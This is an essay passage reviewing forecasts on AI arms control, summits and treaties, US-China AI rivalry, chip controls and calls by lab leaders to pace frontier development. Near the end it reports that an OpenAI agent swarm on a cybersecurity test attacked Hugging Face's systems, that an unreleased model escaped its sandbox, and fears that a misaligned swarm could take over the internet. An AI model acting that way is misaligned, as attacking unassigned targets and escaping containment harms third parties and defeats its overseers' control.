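The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. According to JURIST, the United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia had argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

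The Swiss have a point if the baseline is 2021, because the group was then elaborating "possible measures" and is now supposed to produce a single instrument. But that change in wording took five years, and every further step still needs consensus. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by 2026 but did not get one. The weapons also reached the battlefield without the ban that some people had hoped for in 2015.

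### The General Assembly and a treaty elsewhere

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block it, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons don't bind anyone. It has used them to press for action. In December 2023 it asked the secretary-general for a report on autonomous weapons, and a year later it arranged consultations in New York open to every UN member. On 29 October 2026, in the Assembly's committee on disarmament, 163 countries voted for a resolution that urged the weapons convention to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed the 2024 resolution.

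The 163 votes overstate the support for a ban. The term "an instrument" again allowed states with different aims to vote together, and a few weeks later 98 states were openly willing to consider binding rules.

The Assembly could go further and open treaty negotiations itself. It did this in December 2016 for a ban on nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted a text less than seven months later. No nuclear-armed country has joined. States that wanted to ban landmines also went outside the weapons convention after it produced only weak restrictions in 1996, and they signed their own treaty the next year. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but trade in landmines almost disappeared and members destroyed tens of millions of them. In 2025, though, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the treaty because they feared Russia.

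A treaty outside the convention could help, particularly against the black-market sales that the 2015 signers feared, but it would have the least effect on the weapons of the countries most able to build them. By the end of 2026, nobody had started such a treaty.

### An agency without inspectors and a centre without states

By the end of 2026, no international body had the power to inspect AI labs or license models, although the idea of such an agency had gained prominent supporters. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for work on superintelligence to be overseen by something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed such ideas the following month. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai,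 that would promote development and coordinate policy rather than inspect labs.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rests on a bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get help with civilian nuclear power. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model the same trade for AI. A country that is behind agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

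The leader cannot simply pay the other country to stop racing. If it pays over time, it has no reason to continue once it is so far ahead that the other country can no longer threaten to catch up. The other country can foresee this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the other country can take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. When the prize for coming first is large, however, this bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small.

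Sharing the benefits of AI without spreading dangerous capabilities would be harder than it is for nuclear reactors. A country can run a power station for decades without learning how to build a bomb, though critics of the nuclear bargain think civilian help has sometimes spread weapons technology. In AI, largely the same methods make a model useful in a hospital and powerful in general, so a leader would struggle to find valuable discoveries that it could safely share.

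The cost of computing made a joint centre harder to achieve. CERN's annual budget is somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs, a small fraction of OpenAI's computing bill for 2026. Marcus had proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, but companies did this before governments had agreed to fund such a mission. In November 2025 the European Commission started a pilot called RAISE to pool computing power, data and funding for scientists who use AI. The Commission often compares RAISE with CERN. The pilot may well help research, but it doesn't bring rival powers together to build advanced AI in one place, the part of the idea that would have slowed a race.

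The panel that Canada and France announced began in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI. It had fifteen members, including the United States, which had been reluctant at first. In 2024 the partnership merged its work into that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

### The general agreements on AI

States have signed far more texts about AI than most people expected in 2015. The first important one was the OECD's AI principles, which 42 governments adopted in May 2019. They include recommendations that AI be safe, transparent and accountable. A month later the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them, which brought in China and Russia. The OECD principles have no legal force, but the organisation collects and publishes information on what governments do about them.

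Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to work together to understand the risks but accepted no limits on what anyone could build. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which has appeared in several editions.

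The summits then grew larger, and their safety goals became more modest. In Seoul in May 2024, the companies made the commitments described earlier, and governments discussed agreeing on thresholds for severe risk. The Paris summit of February 2025 had "Action" in its title instead of "Safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. A year later, more than eighty governments, including the United States, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but the projects it offered were voluntary. A forecaster who counted signatures would see steady progress, even though the summits produced almost no obligations.

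Several governments also set up institutes to test advanced models, beginning with Britain and the United States. Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of these institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. The members have run joint tests to see whether they get the same results from the same model, which would be necessary for any agreement that relies on testing. The network has no authority over labs, so its members depend on national law or a company's consent for access. Britain has replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States has also dropped "Safety" from the name of its institute.

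The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the first binding treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed that day. Governments must also ratify the treaty before it binds them, and it needs five ratifications to take effect. Parties must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They may either apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or take other measures. The treaty doesn't cover national defence or most research and development, and states need not apply it to national security, so a lab could train a dangerous model in a country that fully complies.

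In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first two meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel summarises evidence on civilian AI and is not allowed to tell governments what to do.

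| Agreement | Who takes part | What they accept | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | 42 governments at first | Recommendations for national policy | The OECD, from what governments report |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | A statement of shared concern and joint study | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Legal duties on human rights, with wide exemptions | Other parties, from national reports |
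| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Shared methods and joint tests | Institutes test models, where they have access |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | All UN members | Talks and an expert assessment | Nobody |

### No agreement, or none that binds

States have reached many agreements on AI, some of them signed by rival powers, so any forecast in 2016 that they would reach none was wrong. The Council of Europe's treaty, once in force, creates legal duties for states that ratify it, so a forecast that no agreement would be legally binding is also false, though only just. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a stronger counterexample. Although it is a law rather than a treaty, it applies in 27 countries, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows the European Commission to fine them.

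A more careful pessimist would have predicted that no agreement including both the United States and China would set legally binding limits on the development of advanced AI, with outside verification. That prediction was correct at the end of 2026. (Direct talks between the two governments are a separate subject.) The three forecasts sound alike in conversation, so someone who made the first could easily misremember it as the third.

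Optimists can make the same mistake in reverse, by treating meetings and agreements as evidence of restraint. Anyone who predicted in 2018 that the world's governments would meet regularly about AI, endorse common principles and set up a UN panel was right. But a government can endorse the principles without giving up anything it wants to do, so these developments don't show restraint any more than the companies' joint bodies do.

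Crootof's forecast about weapons has held up so far, but it has no deadline, so it could still prove wrong. Ackerman's forecast has not been tested, because no country has ratified a ban that people could break.

### How long arms control usually takes

The 2015 signers cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space as evidence that a ban could work. Forecasters can use such cases to estimate a base rate. The table shows the number of years between a government or campaign's first serious push for an agreement and its adoption or opening for signature.

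| Subject | Start | Treaty | Years | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1958 | 1968 | 10 | International inspections |
| Biological weapons | 1968 | 1972 | 4 | None |
| Chemical weapons | 1968 | 1993 | 25 | International inspections |
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | 1995 | 9 | None |
| Landmines | 1992 | 1997 | 5 | Mainly states' own reports |
| Cluster munitions | 2003 | 2008 | 5 | Mainly states' own reports |

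The median time to reach a treaty is seven years. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, so a forecaster using this table would have expected a treaty by about 2020. By the end of 2026, the campaign had taken longer than five of the six treaties in the table. The two treaties with international inspections took ten and twenty-five years, which suggests that verification causes the delay. The biological weapons treaty was quick because it left out verification, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it.

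But the table includes only negotiations that produced a treaty. States have discussed preventing an arms race in space in Geneva since the 1980s without agreeing on a treaty. The General Assembly called in 1993 for a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, but negotiations have never properly begun. Six years of talks on adding inspections to the biological weapons treaty collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. A fair sample would include these failures, and the base rate for reaching a treaty within ten years would then look closer to 50% than to certainty.

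Most of the differences between AI and these weapons make agreement harder. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and people's estimates of its abilities are often wrong. An inspector looking at a drone can't tell whether next week's software update will let it choose its own targets. Armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, and no large industry depended on them, but AI is useful to almost everyone who would have to accept limits on it.

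The pace is different too. Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer said after the November conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." A treaty that took the median seven years from the 2015 letter would have arrived in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Diplomats would have drafted its definitions for the machines of the previous decade.

However, the largest AI models need huge data centres full of specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, and these are easier to find than a laboratory growing anthrax. Rendall and colleagues also note that advanced AI might itself help to monitor agreements. These differences help the case for a limit on the biggest training runs more than for a ban on autonomous drones, although campaigners and diplomats have put far more work into the ban.

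The history of nuclear weapons also shows that slow progress is not proof of failure. In 1963 President Kennedy told Americans to expect many more nuclear states within a decade, and other observers in the early 1960s predicted dozens. When Kennedy made his forecast, negotiations for the Non-Proliferation Treaty had taken five of their eventual ten years and achieved little. Stafford and Trager point out that about forty countries have had the ability to build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, which they attribute partly to the treaty and partly to military alliances.

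## Rivalry between the United States and China

The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear states. A comparable deal on advanced AI would need the United States and China, where most of the leading labs are. Between 2015 and 2018, forecasters were more pessimistic about cooperation between these two countries than about cooperation between the labs, so their record helps show whether the pessimists were more accurate than the optimists.

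### China's plan and OpenAI's reaction

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, for some Chinese technologies to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030, or about 21% a year. That is fast for a whole industry, but the targets look more like industrial policy than a crash programme to build AGI.

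China's planners called AI a new focus of international competition and noted that developed countries already had strategies for it. They acknowledged Chinese weaknesses, including in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. They also favoured open-source sharing, wanted a part in managing AI globally, and aimed to have the first AI laws and ways of assessing safety in place by 2025. Americans could find support in the plan for treating China as either a rival or a partner. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) also described a good deal of showmanship in Chinese business, where every mid-sized tech company seemed to want a self-driving car.

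The next morning, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about the plan, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. Brockman agreed "100%". He proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company in 2018, and later become a "Government project (when: ??)".

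Brockman's email is partly a plan and partly a forecast. The first step only required OpenAI to stay as it was for five more months. The second was partly right, since OpenAI did create a for-profit subsidiary, but not until March 2019. The third has not happened. OpenAI sells its models to government agencies, but the state is then a customer rather than the owner of a project. The email gives two question marks instead of a date for this step, so it could still happen, and the forecast can never be proved wrong.

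That year, Altman told American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way in China and asked for billions of dollars so that OpenAI could keep up, according to *New Yorker* reporting cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch, and no public evidence of such a project has emerged. Two years earlier, Altman had used almost the same phrase for the lab he wanted to start.

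### Forecasts of an arms race, and of none

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that the country that led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, says that this line had become a commonplace in capitals around the world. Putin also said that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it knew. Three days later, Elon Musk tweeted that national competition for AI superiority was, in his opinion, the most likely cause of a third world war. Neither man gave a date, and nobody can test Putin's claim until some country has a decisive lead.

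The most careful forecast of rivalry was *AI Nationalism*, published in June 2018 by Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor. Hogarth expected rapid progress in AI to unsettle economies and armies so much that governments would have to act, mostly in their own interest. He listed nine things a state could do, from funding research to nationalising companies, ordered roughly from most to least common up to then. He predicted that states would do much more of what was near the bottom of the list, such as blocking foreign takeovers, investments and partnerships.

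Hogarth made several other predictions that people can now check. He expected the US government not to bring antitrust cases against Google or Amazon, because it would care more about its position against China. He expected labs to stop publishing some of their research. He also expected government spending on AI to grow far beyond its level at the time, with total investment possibly rising ten- to a hundredfold. After a period of nationalism, he thought, the world might come to treat AI as a public good. He wanted that outcome and disliked the nationalism, but he kept his hopes separate from his expectations, which few writers on the subject did at the time.

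CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (September 2018) also forecast an arms race, but among many countries rather than just the United States and China. It argued that AI is software, and more like electricity than a weapon, so countries would compete in many separate races.

Some evidence also supported a forecast of more cooperation. Hogarth cited figures from the Oxford researcher Jeffrey Ding showing that American investors made 20 deals with Chinese AI start-ups in 2017, up from 5 the year before. The Hoover Institution noted that MIT announced partnerships with two Chinese AI companies, iFlytek and SenseTime, in 2018. But a forecast extrapolated from those partnerships would have been wrong within two years. In October 2019 the United States put both companies on a trade blacklist, and MIT ended its work with iFlytek a few months later.

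Critics now often accuse AI safety researchers of a different mistake, which was to assume that China would not or could not compete for AGI. The best-known examples are later than 2018:

- In 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the safety company Conjecture, said that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries.
- An essay from the same year argued that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing with America on AGI.
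- In late 2024 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen wrote that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and no race, and that China was content to catch up a few years later if anything important happened.

These dismissals look mistaken after what Chinese labs achieved in 2025, though Branwen's point about the Manhattan Project has held up. They shouldn't count against the forecasters of 2015 to 2018, because the sceptics of that time mostly claimed only that China was behind. Ding estimated in March 2018 that China's overall AI capabilities were about half of America's, and Hogarth thought chips were the weakest part of China's strategy. China was spending $260 billion a year importing semiconductor products, more than it spent on oil.

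Leahy later defended his remark, saying that only Americans were stoking a race to AGI when he made it and that others had joined since. By his account, forecasting a race helped to cause one.

### How race talk could cause a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, had warned of this in November 2017, four months after China's plan came out. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes, such as labs competing for a small number of researchers and states announcing that they meant to lead. But they thought the talk was dangerous even if nobody was racing yet, because leaders who believe they are in a race have less patience for deliberation. If a race did follow, it would encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, and it could increase the risk of conflict. They asked researchers to look for other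 ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

The cooperation game that Askell and colleagues described shows how predictions of a race can help cause one. In the made-up payoffs used earlier, a government gets 10 if both sides cooperate, 0 if it cooperates alone, 8 if it defects alone and 4 if both defect. Suppose it thinks there is a 75% chance that its rival will cooperate. It expects 7.5 from cooperating and 7 from defecting, so it cooperates. Then its advisers read articles about the race and lower their estimate to 60%. The government now expects 6 from cooperating and 6.4 from defecting, so it defects. The rival notices, lowers its own estimate and defects too. The articles then seem to have been right, although neither side had wanted a race.

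But if defecting alone is worth 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both governments will race whether or not anyone writes about a race. The dispute over race talk is therefore largely about payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) tentatively argues that racing to AGI benefits a country only if its opponent races too. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour racing more often assume that China would race whatever America did.

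Transformer, a publication about AI policy, traced how the idea of an AI race with China spread in Washington. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a commission chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing said it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's 2025 proposals for the government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in arguments for looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds the example of Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

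This is good evidence that talk of a race affected American policy, or at least that many well-paid people expected it to. But Ó hÉigeartaigh is also one of the researchers behind the Transformer article, so this evidence isn't an independent test of the 2018 argument.

The evidence that American rhetoric changed China's actions is much weaker. The article's most direct example is an anecdote from a 2025 conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant said that the new American plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

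The article also describes a Chinese government that still isn't racing to AGI, which is a problem for the strongest version of the argument. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The state has made no concerted move to gather computing power in one place, which a serious national project would need. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though two of them wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so their view is not independent. If they are right, the prophecy of a race has, after nine years, fulfilled itself mainly on the American side.

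Some of the rivalry would surely have arisen without lobbyists, because each government could react to the other's plans. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, with 138 billion yuan, before anyone in Silicon Valley was talking about an AI race with China. Its 2017 plan was partly a response to other countries' strategies, including a fairly mild 2016 report from the Obama White House, which people in China read closely, according to Hogarth. In April 2018 Defense One (2018) pointed out that China was pursuing plans to lead while America had no strategy, and the White House announced one early the next year.

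The two countries would probably have competed over chips and military technology regardless of what anyone wrote. The idea of a sprint to AGI seems more likely to have depended on what people wrote, since Chinese planners hardly mentioned it and American companies had good commercial reasons to promote it. Talk of a race probably influenced what Americans thought the countries were competing over more than it influenced whether they competed.

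### Chips, DeepSeek and distillation

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, some officials came to believe AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), two Axios journalists reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had told them privately that every move aimed to keep China from building AGI first.

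Nvidia responded to the controls by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, and Washington then restricted some of those too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the April 2025 ban on one such chip, the H20. The Trump administration soon changed course, and by May 2026 it had authorised exports of the H200, a much stronger chip, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026). Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. One of them, David Sacks, said that winning meant getting the world, including China, to run on American technology. Two successive administrations thus adopted opposite chip policies with the same aim of beating China, so a forecaster who knew only that America would see itself in a race could not have predicted whether it would withhold chips or sell them.

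On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one on many tests. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone could download and run it. It had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. The run used 2,048 Nvidia chips of a type made for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 rules. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, but they were some months behind the strongest American models.

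Phenomenal World (2025) argued that the chip controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. They may well have done both. DeepSeek's engineers became very good at getting results from limited hardware, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Nobody knows how good its models would be if it had been able to buy any chips it wanted.

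Some of the catching up came from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for defence work (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

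China had already answered such complaints. In July its commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). This is plausible, since Chinese labs give their weights away. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but the American complaint differs somewhat because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. People also disagree about how much Chinese distillation matters. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) quotes an American official saying that Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

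Musk's email of July 2017 looks prescient, although "whatever it takes" is too vague to score. Hogarth expected labs to publish less, and they did. But a lab that sells access to its model lets competitors train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. In the 2013 race model, a leader needs a wide lead to be careful, and distillation shrinks that lead even when the leader publishes nothing.

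### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024, which ended without a joint statement. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an agreement between rivals about a catastrophic risk, but a relatively easy one to reach, since neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine and neither had to give anything up. It is not legally binding, and neither side can check what the other builds into its command systems. Rendall and colleagues doubt that assurances of this kind would hold for every nuclear power. The Soviet Union built a system for partly automating retaliation, and a weaker state that is losing ground might be tempted to do the same with AI.

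In 2025 the two governments negotiated mainly about tariffs, chips and rare earths. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. He described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson, 2026). But official interest was growing. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in mid-September that America was open to discussing "shared risks".

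Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng a few days later, shortly before a planned summit between Trump and Xi. The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry didn't say what the officials had discussed. In November Bessent announced that a new dialogue on AI had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

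Including AI in trade talks helps because the officials already know each other and each side has things to offer, such as chips. But it also exposes the AI dialogue to tariff disputes, and the people who run it are experts in trade, not AI safety. By early December neither government had announced any limit on what its labs could build. In 2018 Dafoe counted the fairly cooperative relationship between China and the West as a point in favour of an agreement. By 2026 officials had to rebuild much of that trust before they could rely on it.

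### Which forecasts of rivalry were right

| Forecast | Made | Mark at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State Council: some Chinese AI leads the world by 2025 | July 2017 | Came true, for open-weight models |
| State Council: China is the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 | July 2017 | Not yet due |
| Brockman: a for-profit OpenAI from 2018, then a government project | July 2017 | Partly true; the second part is not yet due |
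| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh: race talk makes a dangerous race more likely | November 2017 | Too vague to score, but well supported for America |
| Hogarth: states compete harder and become more protectionist | June 2018 | Came true |
| Hogarth: no antitrust action against Google or Amazon | June 2018 | False |
| CNAS: many AI arms races, not a face-off between America and China | September 2018 | Partly true |

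The pessimists were right that the two states would treat AI as a contest, and Hogarth was right about most of its general shape but less so about the details. He expected fear of China to protect the big American companies, but the Justice Department sued Google in 2020 and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023. His list of nine policies also leaves out export controls, which became America's main tool in the contest, even though he had identified chips as China's weakest point. CNAS's forecast made a related mistake by relying on AI being software. Training the best models takes enormous amounts of hardware, which few countries can afford and which America could try to withhold.

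Hogarth also thought that governments would eventually outspend companies. He asked what would happen if Britain put something like its annual defence budget of £45 billion into AI. Britain did not spend anything close to that, but OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Hogarth had hoped that countries such as Canada and Singapore could compete directly with the superpowers because the leading companies' computing costs were only in the hundreds of millions, but few governments could afford to compete at 2026 prices.

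Forecasts of a state-run race to AGI have done worst so far. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. By December 2026 neither government was known to have started one. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that the actual race to AGI was mostly between American companies. Chinese labs have since become stronger, but the leading companies are still American, and it is their leaders who most often cite China as a reason not to slow down.

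## Whether visible danger brings rivals together

In September 2026 several of those leaders publicly backed a slowdown. Some people had long expected the labs to compete while AGI was far off, then cooperate once it was close and everyone could see the danger. We can call this idea late-stage cooperation. OpenAI's stop-competing clause is one version of it. Dafoe allowed for another when he wrote that rivals might find a common interest if they came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human survival.

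In the made-up payoffs used earlier, greater danger cut how confident a company must be that its rival will cooperate, before cooperating itself, from 67% to 33%. But more dangerous AI is usually also more valuable, and if racing alone becomes worth 12 instead of 8, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Companies will therefore cooperate at a late stage only if they believe that a lone racer would probably suffer the disaster too. If that belief cuts the value of racing alone to 5, the confidence needed falls to 17%.

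### Hassabis and the last steps to AGI

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind is probably the best-known supporter of the idea. His earliest clearly dated statement on it seems to be a warning, more than a prediction, from a panel at Asilomar in January 2017. He said people should work on the coordination problem now, to avoid a race to the finish in which labs cut corners on safety, and that coordination would be hard once national governments were involved.

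He became more specific later. On DeepMind's podcast in 2022, he said that it might be best to pause the push for better performance when AGI was near, so that the world's best scientists could study the systems in detail. In October 2023 he told *The Guardian* that he would like to see something like CERN for AI safety research, and perhaps one day an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. By early 2025 he was proposing a CERN for AGI itself. At Davos in January 2026 he said he had always hoped that researchers would take the final steps together, rigorously and scientifically, and that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in.

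Hassabis traces this hope back to DeepMind's early years, and he may well be right. But the comparison with CERN seems to date from about 2023, so it can't be scored as a forecast from 2015 to 2018, and it wouldn't be scored anyway because it is a wish. Nobody had acted on it by December 2026.

A joint laboratory would solve the problem in the 2013 race model, because there would be no second team to race against and everyone would share in the result. But someone would have to run it, and OpenAI's founders distrusted Hassabis, so they would hardly have handed their work to a project he led. By September 2026, Hassabis had published a proposal for a standards body for frontier AI. Rivals would give up much less under that proposal, since each would keep its own lab.

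### The July letter and the September essay

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the labs now had a real example of AI agents attacking a target nobody had assigned them.

On 28 July employees of the leading labs published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the labs might be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signers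 included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who had explained in February why Anthropic would no longer promise to pause alone.

The signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. Even so, publishing their names let each lab's staff see that people at rival labs shared their fears. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. In the cooperation game, that knowledge raises the probability each company puts on the other cooperating.

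OpenAI, meanwhile, slowed down on its own. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he and many colleagues really did believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance within a decade at more than 10%. Three days later *Fortune* asked Altman why he didn't get into a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and come up with a plan. "I think that will happen," he said (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI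 companies*). He also said that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable.

The next day, 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Earlier in 2026 he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Now he wrote that the labs "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a misaligned swarm would do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

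Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the best argument for cooperating late, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A year of delay is worth more when researchers have dangerous models to study. But labs could have used an earlier pause to agree on rules and ways of checking them, which doesn't require powerful models.

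He proposed three steps. First, each lab would let outside evaluators check whether it kept its safety commitments, giving them roughly the access that its own employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two depended on other labs and governments.

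Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the call. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman accepted the shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it would be worth it. Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. This work therefore probably began in August or earlier, before Amodei's essay. Lehane said the labs were working to "prioritize safety", which could mean anything from swapping test results to planning a joint pause.

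It was still unclear what they had agreed on. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. It also predicted that OpenAI would find out how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree. By early December, no lab had published a pact of the kind Altman had hinted at.

### The White House accord

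Any slowdown backed by the American government also needed President Trump's support, and he had long opposed stricter rules for AI. On 29 September he brought the heads of the industry to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

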